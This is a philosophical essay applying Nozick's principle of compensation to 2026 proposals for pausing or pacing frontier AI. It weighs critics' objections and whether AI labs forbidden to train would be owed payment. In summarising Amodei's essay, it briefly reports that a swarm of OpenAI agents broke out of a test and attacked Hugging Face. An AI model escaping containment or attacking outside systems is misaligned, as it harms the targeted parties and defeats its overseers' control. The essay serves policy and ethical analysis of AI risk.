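# Nozick's Principle of Compensation and What a Pause in AI Development Would Owe

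## Nozick's principle and the proposed pauses in AI development

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1938–2002) proposed the principle of compensation in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of a state that does little beyond protecting people's rights. Roughly, people who forbid someone's risky conduct to protect themselves must compensate that person for the disadvantage this causes. Nozick's main example is forbidding a person with epilepsy to drive.

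During 2026, executives, employees and critics of the leading AI companies argued about whether to slow or stop work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some of the measures they discussed would amount to a pause, meaning a compulsory, temporary ban on training or deploying AI systems above a stated level. Such a ban would stop companies from doing something that might harm a great many people or nobody, so it at least resembles the bans Nozick had in mind. Nozick never considered whether a pause would leave anyone owing compensation, and there seems to be no published application of his principle to the question. Every step from his text to AI is therefore an inference.

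### Rights, boundaries and risk

Nozick starts from rights that people hold without any government having granted them. Rabinowitz writes in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions* that these natural rights "limit what other people, including agents of the state, may do". They do not set goals for a society to pursue. Nozick works out their content by asking when one person may use force against another in a state of nature, where there is no government, and he then holds officials to the same limits. He concludes that the only legitimate state is a minimal one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* describes this state as confined to protecting rights of life, liberty, property and contract.

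An act that infringes someone's rights over their person or property without their consent is a boundary crossing. Nozick opposes allowing all boundary crossings on the condition that compensation is paid afterwards, mainly because this would cause fear. A man who is told that someone may break his arm, and that he will then receive $500 more than full compensation, will still be afraid. Much of the fear in a society with this rule would fall on people who are never attacked and so are never paid. But Nozick also opposes punishing everyone who crosses a boundary without prior consent, because people would then be punished for accidents, and because it is sometimes impossible to find out in advance whose consent is needed.

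Risk makes this much harder, because a risky act may cross no boundary at all. Nozick asks how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation, and considers setting a cutoff in terms of expected harm, the probability of the harm multiplied by a measure of its size. The natural-rights tradition holds that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights. If the cutoff is a penny, then a car journey with a one-in-a-million chance of doing $100,000 worth of damage is also a violation, since its expected harm is ten cents. If the cutoff is higher, stealing a penny is no longer a violation. (The figures are illustrative, but Nozick raises the difficulty himself.) He finds it "difficult to imagine a principled way" for the tradition to draw the line, and he says that nobody has produced a satisfactory theory that does without one.

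Having no line, he sets out three ways of treating a risky act:

1. Forbid it, and punish whoever does it, even if he pays for the damage or does none.
2. Permit it, provided that he pays the people whose boundaries he actually crosses.
3. Permit it, provided that he pays everyone he puts at risk, whether or not any harm follows.

Nozick thinks it is fairer to pay everyone at risk, but this would require measuring each risk and making an enormous number of tiny payments. Paying only the actual victims costs far less to administer. Each scheme can partly be converted into the other. People who receive small sums for bearing a risk can pool them to compensate whoever is harmed, and where only victims are paid, a person can sell in advance the payment that would go to his estate if he died. Death is the hardest case, because money cannot compensate the dead. Nozick suggests that the next best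 thing might be to pay everyone who ran the risk. If the feared harm from AI is the death of most people, a promise to pay the victims afterwards is worth very little, and the practical options are a ban or payment beforehand.

### The epileptic driver

Suppose the right rule for some activity is that people pay for the damage they cause, but some people have neither the money nor the insurance to pay. Nozick is uneasy both about forbidding these people to do it and about allowing them to. Allowing it makes some people bear the losses from others' freedom, while forbidding it restricts people who might never have harmed anyone.

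Nozick's example of the second kind of unfairness is the person with epilepsy, who might drive all his life without hurting anyone, so that banning him from driving may not reduce the harm to others at all. Nobody can identify the harmless driver in advance, but Nozick asks why that driver should bear the full burden of everyone else's ignorance. In a society that depends on cars, a ban seriously disadvantages him, and alternatives such as taxis or a chauffeur cost money.

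Nozick thinks it far too broad to say that people who gain safety from a ban must "make it up" to those they restrict. He says I owe nothing to a man whom I stop, in self-defence, from playing Russian roulette on me. Similarly, if a factory's neighbours keep its owner from using an efficient but very dangerous process, they don't owe him for the lost profit, even though the process would be harmless if all went well.

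His first repair limits the debt to activities that nearly everyone engages in and that matter in people's lives, when one person does them more dangerously than others. This covers driving but not the roulette or the special process. Nozick sees that this fails because any act can be described in many ways. Under a broad enough description, the roulette player is "having fun" and the manufacturer is "earning a living", as everyone does.

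Nozick therefore bases compensation on how the ban affects the person, not on the kind of act banned. The ban must disadvantage him, which means hampering him compared with the normal situation of others. This is a narrower test than whether he is worse off than he would otherwise have been. A man who loses his only way of earning a living is disadvantaged, but a manufacturer who loses his most profitable process and still has other profitable ones is not, even if all his competitors are allowed to keep their best process because theirs happens to be safe.

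In its final wording, Nozick's principle requires compensating people "disadvantaged by being forbidden to do actions that only might harm others" for the disadvantages "foisted upon them in order to provide security for the others". The word "only" excludes acts that are certain to violate rights, which anyone may forbid without compensation. The compensation need only remove the disadvantage, so it may be much less than the forbidden act would have earned.

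Nozick also treats the required compensation as a check on the ban. If the people seeking added security would gain less from the ban than it would disadvantage those it restricts, they will be unable or unwilling to pay enough compensation and so will not impose it. Nozick thinks this is the right result.

Nozick openly leaves a large gap in his account. He says that one might use a theory of disadvantage to state the principle, "if one had it", but he does not have one. He also has to defend the odd idea of a right to forbid that holds only if one pays compensation. He finds the cases of the driver and the manufacturer clear enough, but a company that has lost its main business and kept several smaller ones falls between them, and he gives little help in placing it.

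### What the principle does for the state

Nozick used the principle to answer individualist anarchists, who object that any state violates rights because it claims a monopoly of force and makes some people pay for the protection of others. He imagines people in a state of nature who hire private protective agencies, one of which comes to dominate its territory. A few independents don't join and prefer to do their own punishing when they are wronged. The agency may forbid them to use unreliable methods on its clients, because those methods risk punishing the innocent. But the independents might never have hurt an innocent person, and the ban leaves them vulnerable to the agency's clients, whom they can no longer threaten to punish. Like the epileptic driver, they are therefore owed compensation. The cheapest way for the clients to provide it is to protect the independents against those same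 clients, below cost if they cannot afford the fee. This subsidy looks like redistribution, but the clients owe it as compensation. The agency then protects everyone in its territory and has become a minimal state.

Nozick also limits the debt to those who benefit from the prohibition. He imagines an agency that sells a second policy covering theft and assault but not risky private punishment. Holders of that policy would owe the independents nothing, since nobody forbade the independents anything on their behalf.

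### Who would have to stop, and for how long

The best-known call for a pause in AI is an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. As The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* recounts, signatories including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The labs did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Other researchers, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, objected that the letter was about hypothetical future threats and ignored existing misuse of AI. Frontier models have long since surpassed GPT-4, the threshold the letter set.

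A short public statement of October 2025 called instead for a prohibition on anyone developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental work. The prohibition would have no fixed length and would stay until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could go ahead "safely and controllably", and strong public support as well. If either condition were never met, it would be a permanent ban rather than a pause. The difference matters for compensation, because a disadvantage that lasts six months is much smaller than one that lasts indefinitely.

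Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that employees of AI companies had signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing the automation of AI research, should that become necessary. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, put the number of signatures at 1,224 and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* observed that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause. Granting the whole request would not have prohibited anyone from doing anything, so Nozick's principle would not have required compensation.

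Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further that September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei granted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he feared what a more capable swarm could do within six to twelve months. His case therefore rests on risk, which is the only ground on which Nozick's principle could apply.

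His plan had three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each frontier company, common limits on the pace of progress at companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He did not specify how long the pacing should last, though he thought "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger. He said that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

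In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", then outlined compulsory limits to be set by law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the details. The law would bind frontier companies but not smaller ones. After a large jump in capability, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could also block the training or deployment of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposed no values for the thresholds.

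An order that keeps a company from training a model above a stated level until it meets a safety standard is a compulsory, temporary ban. Amodei would not call it a pause, but Nozick's principle depends on whether someone has been forbidden to act, whatever the law is called. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei never says whether he would want a full pause if it bound every relevant party, including China. The complaint is fair, because Amodei's worry about authoritarian states developing powerful AI first would not count against such a pause.

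On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). These limits would cap capability and have no end date.

### Voluntary pauses and government orders

Most of the pauses that took place in 2026 were voluntary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman's statement that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. The pause lasted a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express. In September OpenAI also halted the rollout of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

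Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January 2027. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, that small-scale research will continue, and that the wait will be longer if safety work is not good enough by January. The company is also testing a rule that a new frontier model can't be used for capability research on its successor for 14 days after training ends. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

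Nozick's principle requires no compensation here, because nobody forbade anything. A company that holds back its own model is like a driver with epilepsy who decides to stop driving. The delay may still be expensive. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raising about $81 billion according to KTVU, and announced the postponement eleven days later. A shareholder who thinks the delay foolish has a complaint against the management, but no claim to compensation from the public, even though the delay makes the public safer.

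The same holds for a slowdown that companies agree on among themselves, because each party consents and a company that stays out remains free to train. In a September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws urged the labs to work together on pacing, but a lab could decline. If the lawmakers had attached a penalty to refusal, the labs' restraint would not have been voluntary, even if some of them were willing.

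No government appears to have ordered a halt to frontier training by early December 2026. The nearest case concerns deployment. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and barred foreign nationals from using them. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported that the company then suspended both for all users. DiMolfetta's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026) reported that the government's ground was national security. The order was therefore a real prohibition based on danger to others, but it was narrow. It applied only to foreign nationals, and American customers lost access only because of how Anthropic complied. Nozick writes about people who are themselves forbidden to act, and it is not obvious that his principle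 covers customers who lose a service as a side effect.

Krueger (2026), in *Trump's Anthropic Action Proves International AI Moratorium Is Possible*, seems to conclude too much from the order. One government acted against one company in its own jurisdiction, over access to finished models. By November, Anthropic had released the successors to those models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

A court could go further. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* links to a story about a lawsuit that seeks to stop AI development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Such an injunction would bind the companies against their will and cover both training and release.

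## Whether anyone can have a right to forbid only if they pay

Nozick himself raises an objection to his principle. If you have a right to forbid someone's risky act, you owe nothing for using that right. If you don't, you should leave the person alone, and offering him money does not excuse you. So it seems that it can never be right both to forbid an act and to pay for forbidding it.

Nozick replies that this dilemma is "too short". You may have a right to forbid an act "but only provided you compensate those to whom it is forbidden". On this view, people who ban an epileptic from driving act within their rights only if they compensate him, and otherwise they wrong him.

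Conditional rights are common. A tenant, for example, may live in a flat provided she pays the rent. But her landlord agreed to those terms, and the driver never agreed to the ban. So far Nozick has shown only that a right of this kind is possible. He still has to explain why people may impose the ban without first reaching an agreement with the driver, and why they may pay him as little as the principle allows.

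### Why nobody has to buy the driver's agreement

Nozick usually wants people to get consent before they cross someone's boundary, partly because of how the gains would otherwise be divided. Suppose a film company would pay up to $1,000 to use a farmer's field for a day, and the farmer would accept anything above $200. Any price in between leaves both better off, and Nozick knows of no compelling theory of the just price that would pick one, so he leaves the price to the two parties. If the company could use the field without asking and pay $200 afterwards, the farmer would be no worse off, but the company would take the whole gain.

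As with the farmer, everyone knows who the dangerous driver is and can talk to him. But Nozick doesn't think they should have to hire him to stay off the road, because people who pay him to stay at home are no better off than if he had never come near them. The film company, by contrast, is better off than it would be if the farmer had never existed.

Nozick builds this contrast into the idea of an unproductive exchange, roughly a deal in which the buyer gains only relief from something the seller would otherwise do to him. Suppose your neighbour plans to put up a hideous structure on his own land, as he has a right to do. If he wants the structure and you pay him to drop the plan, Nozick counts the exchange as productive, even though you would be better off if the neighbour did not exist. If he drew up the plan only so that you would pay him to abandon it, the exchange is unproductive. Nozick's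 test is to imagine that everyone knew such deals were impossible. A neighbour who only wanted your money would then have no reason to make the plan, and you would be no worse off for being unable to buy him off.

Blackmail fits the same description. The victim values the blackmailer's silence and pays for it, but he would be no worse off if the blackmailer did not exist or if nobody could sell silence. Nozick concludes that a seller of silence may charge only for what he gives up by keeping quiet. That includes what others would have paid him for the information, but not what the victim would pay him to suppress it. An ordinary blackmailer with no other buyer gives up nothing, so he may charge nothing.

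Nozick treats an author differently if, while researching a book, he comes across a secret that would help its sales. The author may charge the person who wants it kept quiet, but only the royalties he expects to lose. To use invented figures, if the secret would bring in an extra $20,000 and its subject would pay $500,000 to suppress it, the author may ask for $20,000. Nozick adds in a footnote that a writer who delights in revealing secrets "may charge differently", presumably because he also loses that pleasure. A racketeer who enjoys hurting people can't charge for his lost pleasure, because he had no right to hurt them.

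The dangerous driver resembles the author more than the blackmailer. The people he endangers would be as well off if he did not exist, but he drives to get to work, not to be paid to stay off the road. In such cases, Nozick says people may forbid the activity without negotiating if the risk is serious enough and all they gain from the restraint is a lower chance of suffering a boundary crossing that nobody may commit on purpose. They then owe the driver only for the disadvantage the ban causes him.

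Later in the book, Nozick adds that the dangerous person has a monopoly, since only he can sell his own restraint. No competitor can undercut him, and Nozick sees no reason to judge fairness by a monopolist's price. He allows that the seller would have less power if the aim were only to keep the total danger below some level. It may then be enough to restrain some of the dangerous people, so they would have a reason to compete on price.

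### How Nozick arrives at the smallest payment

The person's compensation could be measured in three ways. Market compensation is the price he would have negotiated beforehand, which for the author could be anything up to $500,000. Full compensation leaves him exactly as well off, by his own preferences, as if nobody had stopped him, and for the author this is $20,000. Compensation for disadvantage, the measure in Nozick's principle, is usually smaller still. The author might receive nothing if he can still publish the rest of his book and earn an ordinary living from it, although Nozick does not apply this measure to him.

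The argument about unproductive exchange gives a good reason to reject market compensation. A man who is stopped from endangering people does not lose the money he could have charged for agreeing not to, because he could charge it only if he were allowed to endanger them. But this argument supports full compensation, and Nozick at first says that full compensation is all the person need receive. Two pages later he requires payment only for disadvantages. The blackmail cases cannot justify this further reduction, since the author who is paid to leave a secret out of his book recovers everything he would have earned by including it.

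Nozick admits that the fact that the exchange is unproductive does not explain why the people under the ban need not be restored to the position they would otherwise have had. He gives his explanation some sixty pages later, when he discusses restraining people because they are likely to be dangerous. People are allowed to restrain someone dangerous, which suggests that they owe him nothing. But he might have lived unrestrained without harming anyone, which suggests that they owe him full compensation. Nozick thinks that both considerations count, and that compensation for disadvantage is their "(moral) vector resultant", as when two forces act on one object. He denies that it is a compromise he adopts because he can't tell which view is correct.

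I don't think the image of opposing forces is enough to support the argument. The resultant of two forces depends on their strengths, and Nozick doesn't say how strong these considerations are. They make it plausible that the right payment lies somewhere between nothing and full compensation, but many amounts fall in that range, including half of full compensation.

There is a better reason, though Nozick doesn't give it in this form. The manufacturer's extra profit from his dangerous process depended on his neighbours' putting up with the risk, and it is hard to see why they should replace it. The driver, though, loses something that nearly everyone around him keeps, and he loses it for their safety. If a ban is unfair because it leaves one person worse off than everyone else for their sake, a payment that brings him back to their level removes the unfairness. This defends the smallest measure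 only to someone who accepts that account of unfairness. An owner who thinks any interference with him is wrong will still want full compensation.

Nozick admits he is "not completely comfortable" with the principle, but says it may be all right to begin with one in "a somewhat fuzzy state" if something like it will do. He jokes that this plea would meet a frosty reception from supporters of H. L. A. Hart's principle of fairness, which he attacks in the next chapter. Hart's principle holds that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme must do their share in it. Nozick objects with a story about neighbours who take turns running a public address system and expect you to give up a day to it because you have enjoyed some of the music. He treats such counterexamples as enough to reject Hart's principle, so his critics may fairly use counterexamples against his.

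### Whether payment can make a ban rightful

Several critics have raised the original dilemma again. In essays collected in *Reading Nozick* (1981), the philosophers Robert Holmes and Jeffrey Paul both argue that there are no activities that may be prohibited only if compensation is paid. Paul argues that if a risky activity violates rights, stopping it is legitimate defence and the person doing it is owed no payment, while if it violates no rights, stopping it by force is itself a wrong.

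By itself, this objection repeats the complaint that Nozick answered. It assumes that every risky act either violates a right or must be left alone, and Nozick proposes that some acts fall into neither category. He proposed this because he could find no principled probability at which a risk becomes a violation, so a third category for acts near the disputed range of probabilities is at least reasonable.

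The complaint is more serious for Nozick's use of the principle to justify the state. He holds that anyone may resist, in self-defence, an unreliable or unfair method of deciding who is guilty. If so, an independent has no right to use such a method against the agency's clients, and the agency merely defends them when it stops him. He then resembles the man playing Russian roulette on someone else, to whom Nozick says we owe nothing. Robert Paul Wolff makes a related point in the same collection. From the agency's point of view, it forbids only improper methods, so it has taken nothing from the independent that he should have had. Nozick can answer that the agency owes compensation because its ban leaves the independent exposed to its clients. But he then needs to explain why the same reasoning never entitles the roulette player to compensation. The conditional right is much more convincing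 for the driver, who does nothing improper, than for the independent, whose case Nozick designed it to settle.

Roark (2007), in *Nozick's Failed Defense of the Just State*, argues on behalf of anarchists who take individual rights as seriously as Nozick does. He accepts that the ban on epileptic drivers has some appeal, but he thinks that using force on someone who has violated nobody's rights, and may never do so, violates that person's rights however much he is compensated. He imagines that geneticists can estimate how likely people are to commit serious rights violations, and that they put the likelihood for Luke, a 21-year-old, at over 90 per cent. On Roark's reading, Nozick's principle would let others remove Luke from free society if they compensated him, which Roark thinks would be plainly unjust.

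Luke is a poor test of the principle, however. Nozick distinguishes harms that will come about without any further choice from harms that depend on someone's later decision to do wrong. In the second case, he holds that others may not restrain the person in advance, even if they compensate him for the disadvantage. An epileptic does not choose to have a seizure, but Luke would have to choose to attack someone. Roark acknowledges in a note that Nozick is sceptical about preventive restraint, but says that the principle of compensation would still permit it. The principle alone would permit it, but Nozick combines it with this limit on restraint.

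Roark's general claim survives this reply, because it covers the driver as well as Luke. Its weakness is that Roark also allows some force against people who have not yet harmed anyone. He says that a person may defend herself before the knife pierces her skin, and that people may stop someone from playing Russian roulette on them with a six-chambered gun. So a one-in-six chance of death is enough to justify force. Roark is unsure about the drunk driver, and presumably a chance of one in a hundred million is not enough, so he must draw a line somewhere in between. Nozick's difficulty was that nobody knows where to draw it. Roark criticises Nozick for not saying how great a threat must be, but he doesn't say either.

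He proposes instead that people be allowed to act, and that if they violate someone's rights, the victim or her agents may collect restitution afterwards. This works well enough for harms like broken windows, but badly when the victim is dead or the person responsible cannot pay. Those cases raised the question of forbidding risky acts in the first place.

Roark also considers what evidence could justify a ban. He imagines two groups of equal size, distinguished by skin colour. When they enforce their own rights, members of one group misuse force in 70 per cent of cases and members of the other in 2 per cent. He denies that anyone may disarm the whole first group on the basis of its average, since something relevant must be known about each person. I agree with him about this case, but the requirement is hard to apply, because any estimate of the risk from one epileptic driver also comes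 from the record of people like him. The cases differ because seizures cause crashes, while skin colour does not cause anyone to misjudge guilt. A ban based on a group's record is easier to defend when the group's members share the trait that makes the activity dangerous.

Roark also attacks the role of fear in Nozick's book. Suppose a psychic with an excellent record announces that Tom is a demon who will destroy the world. Tom is harmless, but most people are now terrified of him, and reasonably so. Roark says Tom owes them nothing for their fear, because nobody has a right not to be afraid of what others rightfully do. He is surely right that Tom owes nothing, but Nozick uses fear as a reason for forbidding certain boundary crossings and does not require every frightening person to pay. Nozick also says people may stop an independent who uses a very unreliable method only once in ten years,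 which would frighten hardly anyone. The ban on risky acts can therefore stand without the argument from fear, and Nozick has his own doubts about that argument. He says that if people who grew up among frequent attacks became used to them, fear would not be a very deep explanation of why we forbid such acts.

The form of compensation is also a problem. Nozick's agency compensates independents by protecting them, and Roark objects that nobody can compensate a person with something he would rather not have. An independent may despise the agency and value looking after himself above almost everything. David Miller similarly argues that if an independent reasonably believes his own method is more reliable than the agency's, the agency's protection will not make up for losing it. The critics are right, though the agency could still pay such a person in money. The sum might have to be large, and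 a few independents might accept no sum at all. Under the smallest measure of compensation, Nozick can say that the agency owes them only relief from being hampered, whether or not they are satisfied. But he can then no longer claim that the people under the ban have no complaint left.

### Paying for a boundary crossing is a different idea

Nozick opposes a general permission to cross people's boundaries and pay them afterwards, partly because it uses people as means and leaves their plans open to arbitrary interference. His principle of compensation is easily confused with this permission. Eric Mack, another libertarian philosopher, argues that crossing and compensating brings an economic conception of rights into a theory that otherwise treats rights as limits on what people may do. If banning the driver were simply a boundary crossing with compensation, Nozick's own objections would apply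 to the ban.

Nozick says that a ban with compensation is not an ordinary boundary crossing. Compensation for an ordinary crossing has to bring the victim back to where he was, but compensation for disadvantage need not. Nozick considers redrawing the boundary so that a ban crosses it only when it disadvantages someone. That would turn the payment into ordinary compensation, but he thinks it would distort the matter.

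This makes his position consistent, but if the ban crosses no boundary of the driver's, it is unclear why the prohibitors owe him anything. Nozick says that deeper principles might supply the reason but does not elaborate. The driver has not consented to the ban, just as the farmer does not consent to a trespass, and the driver may have arranged his whole working life around his car. Whether his lack of consent matters depends on whether he had a right to drive. Rabinowitz finds such a right in Nozick's presumption in favour of liberty, and Nozick does seem to think there is some case for it. But he never says that the right is as strong as the farmer's right to his field. The principle requires it to be weaker, so that others may override it without asking, but strong enough that they owe the driver something when they do.

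### Blackmail, wealth and many small risks

Rabinowitz thinks that no principle like Nozick's can work. Part of his case concerns blackmail. Nozick says early in the book that nobody may forbid an act merely because it makes others worse off; the act must also cross someone's boundary. But telling the truth about a man's past doesn't cross his boundary, so Nozick must either permit blackmail or give up the earlier claim. Libertarians such as Murray Rothbard accept blackmail as an ordinary sale, and Nozick contrasts his view with theirs. Rabinowitz concludes that Nozick has given up the earlier claim.

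Nozick's treatment of the author and the neighbour is even harder to reconcile. Both have a motive other than being paid to stop, and in both cases the buyer would be better off if the seller did not exist. Yet Nozick lets the neighbour charge whatever you will pay and the author only his lost royalties. Rabinowitz finds no reason in Nozick for the difference. He adds that Nozick's rule would seem to let a company president who rose by fraud and blackmail silence an author by paying his lost royalties, a result Rabinowitz calls outrageous. He also imagines Otto, who threatens to sell his house to a black family only so that his racist neighbour Archie will pay him not to. If that motive makes the exchange unproductive, Archie may apparently forbid the sale.

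These examples seem to me decisive against what Nozick says about secrets and neighbours. They count much less against what he says about risk, because dangerous driving threatens people or their property, and selling a house, opening a shop or publishing the truth does not. His rule for risky acts covers only boundary crossings that nobody may commit on purpose. So Nozick could let the author charge whatever he likes for not publishing and still deny that the driver may do so for not driving.

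Rabinowitz also offers what he calls a friendly amendment. Nozick suggests that if a man's only possible enjoyment were playing Russian roulette on someone with a 100,000-chamber gun, those who forbid it should perhaps compensate him. Rabinowitz would ask whether the ban leaves the man worse off than he would be if the person he endangers did not exist. The roulette player needs a victim, so the ban does not leave him worse off by this comparison, and he can claim nothing. A driver would be just as happy on an empty road, so a ban on driving does leave him worse off. The amendment improves on Nozick's principle because it explains why we owe the roulette player nothing even if his life is otherwise joyless, and it does not need a theory of disadvantage, which Nozick lacks.

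Rabinowitz's other objections concern who can afford to forbid dangerous activities. Nozick says in a footnote that a community too poor to pay full compensation for disadvantage may still restrain dangerous people, as long as it shares the burden until both sides are about equally well off. Rabinowitz applies this to individuals, which is fair because Nozick insists that groups have no rights beyond those of their members. Very poor people could then move next to a dangerous factory and order it to close without paying the owner anything. They could do this even if it ruined him, as long as he ended up no worse off than them. But if some poor people opened a factory using the same process as their only way out of poverty, their neighbours would have to pay them enough to escape poverty or else live with the danger.

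The footnote softens this second case, because poor neighbours need not pay beyond the point of equality. The danger would remain only for neighbours who could afford the ban but would rather not pay for it. Still, Rabinowitz is right that forbidding the same process, with the same chance of killing the same people, would be cheap if one owner ran it and expensive if another did. Nozick has to accept this, because he makes the compensation owed depend on what happens to the person who must stop. I find this less strange than Rabinowitz does, because although the neighbours have equally good reason to want either factory closed, only one of the owners has nothing to fall back on.

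Rabinowitz's objection about accumulated risk is harder to answer. If one person owns a group of factories that together frighten everyone nearby, though no single factory would, Rabinowitz thinks Nozick would let the neighbours forbid the whole operation. But if the owner sells each factory to a different buyer, the neighbours lose their right to stop any of them, because no single factory is dangerous enough to forbid, even though the air is as dangerous as before. Nozick agrees that many small risks can add up to a problem. He says that people may act against the total, but that no group in a state of nature has the right to pick who may continue and who must stop.

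Rabinowitz would therefore give up the idea that a single person must be able to enforce every rule about risk alone. He wants public rules for the total risk in an area, with democratic procedures to decide who makes and enforces them. That would be a large concession from Nozick, though Rabinowitz grants that it would not by itself require the state to do anything beyond protecting people. He has shown that the principle is incomplete, because it does not help when the danger comes from many people's acts combined, but he has not shown that it gives the wrong answer when one person's act is dangerous enough to forbid.

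Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that the attempt "fails at every step". Even if he is right, the principle of compensation could still be true. Nozick needed it to get from private protection agencies to a state, but someone who already accepts that there are governments can ask whether governments owe anything to the people they stop.

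### What an AI laboratory could charge for stopping

Suppose a company is about to train a frontier model that the public fears, and it offers not to train the model in return for the most the public would pay to avoid the danger. The more likely the model was to kill people, the more the company could charge. Nozick's argument rules out this price because the public would gain only a lower chance of harm from the deal. If the risk was serious enough to justify a ban, the public could forbid the training run and would owe the company at most compensation for the disadvantages the ban imposed on it.

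On Roark's view, the company would do better or worse depending on the risk. If the danger amounted to an attack, people could stop the run in self-defence and pay nothing. If it did not, they would have no right to stop it, and the company could hold out for the market price. A great deal of money would then depend on when a danger counts as an attack, which Roark does not specify.

Suppose a company has no commercial use for a training run and announces one only to be paid to cancel it. Its position is the same as that of the neighbour with the sham building plan. The company gives up nothing by cancelling, so it may not charge for doing so. Rabinowitz's amendment leads to the same result, because the company would not have planned the run if the public were not afraid of it. If the company did want a small run and announced a large one to raise the price, it could charge only for giving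 up the small one.

A company's motive would be hard to prove. Rabinowitz warns that people could reasonably fear a rule that others can apply only by judging their motives, and a company is unlikely to admit to a sham. Its earlier conduct would be better evidence. A company that had rented the computing capacity and signed up customers before anyone mentioned compensation could claim much more credibly that it meant to train the model than one that announced its plans the week after.

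## Whether training frontier AI is the kind of risk the principle covers

Whether a pause in AI development would require compensation depends first on which of Nozick's examples training frontier AI resembles. Nozick thinks the public owes compensation to an epileptic who is forbidden to drive, but not to a man who is forbidden to play Russian roulette on someone else. Either man might have hurt nobody, so the chance of harm alone can't explain why only the driver has a claim.

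### Why the roulette player has no claim

Nozick treats his verdict on the roulette case as obvious and hardly argues for it. Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, separates two kinds of player. A cynical player threatens to pull the trigger only so that his victim will pay him not to, and he gets no compensation for the same reason a blackmailer gets none. A sincere player actually wants to play. Handfield accepts that a ban makes the sincere player worse off, but thinks Nozick denies this player compensation because losing an unimportant or socially undesirable activity doesn't count as a disadvantage.

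Rabinowitz calls the roulette aggressive because the player, unlike the driver, needs a victim. He calls driving a non-aggressive risk because its danger is a by-product of a legitimate purpose.

A company that trains a frontier model is closer to the driver on both counts, because it wants a product to sell and would be glad if the model endangered nobody. Critics who compare AI laboratories to roulette players have a point about the size of the danger, but they are wrong about what the laboratories want. Good intentions don't guarantee compensation, since Nozick also denies it to the owner of the dangerous manufacturing process. But the public needs a better reason to pay a well-meaning company nothing than the one that rules out paying the cynical roulette player.

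### Writing software, or building something that might escape

Nozick's first version of the principle covered only important activities that nearly everyone engages in and that one person does more dangerously than others. He abandoned it for reasons that a dispute over a pause would illustrate.

If a legislature banned training above a stated level, a company could claim compensation under this version by describing the forbidden act as writing software. Millions of people write software, much of working life depends on it, and the company merely does it more dangerously. If someone objected that most people have never written a program, the company's lawyers could call the act "developing a product" instead. Described this way, the company is like the driver, and the public would owe it compensation. The government's lawyers could describe the same act as creating a system that might escape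 human control. Only a handful of companies do that, and other people get along well without doing it, so the public would owe nothing.

Both descriptions fit the act. If we preferred the government's because it names the feature that makes people want the ban, the same rule would defeat the driver's claim. People ban him because he might have a seizure at the wheel, and driving while liable to seizures is also unusual. Nearly every forbidden act looks abnormal when its description includes the danger and normal when it doesn't. Nozick doesn't make this argument, but it suggests that no better choice of description would have rescued his first version of the principle.

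Under the final version of the principle, compensation depends on how a ban affects the person rather than on the kind of act banned. Whether lawyers describe the act as "software" or "escape", the company loses the same contracts and its staff lose the same work, so the description can't change what they should receive. Nozick admits that some of the difficulty returns when choosing whom to compare them with. But the final version can cover activities that almost nobody does, provided that losing them hampers the person compared with others, so the novelty of frontier training is no reason to exclude it.

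### Dangers that depend on someone else's wrongdoing

As the case of Luke showed, Nozick does not let people restrain someone in advance when the harm depends on a later decision to do wrong, even if they compensate him. He illustrates this with two countries that frighten a neighbour. One is building up its army and might attack once it is strong enough. The other has started the countdown on a device that will, with some probability, conquer the neighbour. Even if neutral experts consider the two disasters equally probable, Nozick says the neighbour may act in self-defence only against the device, because it needs no further decision to do harm, whereas the army will harm nobody unless its leaders later decide to attack.

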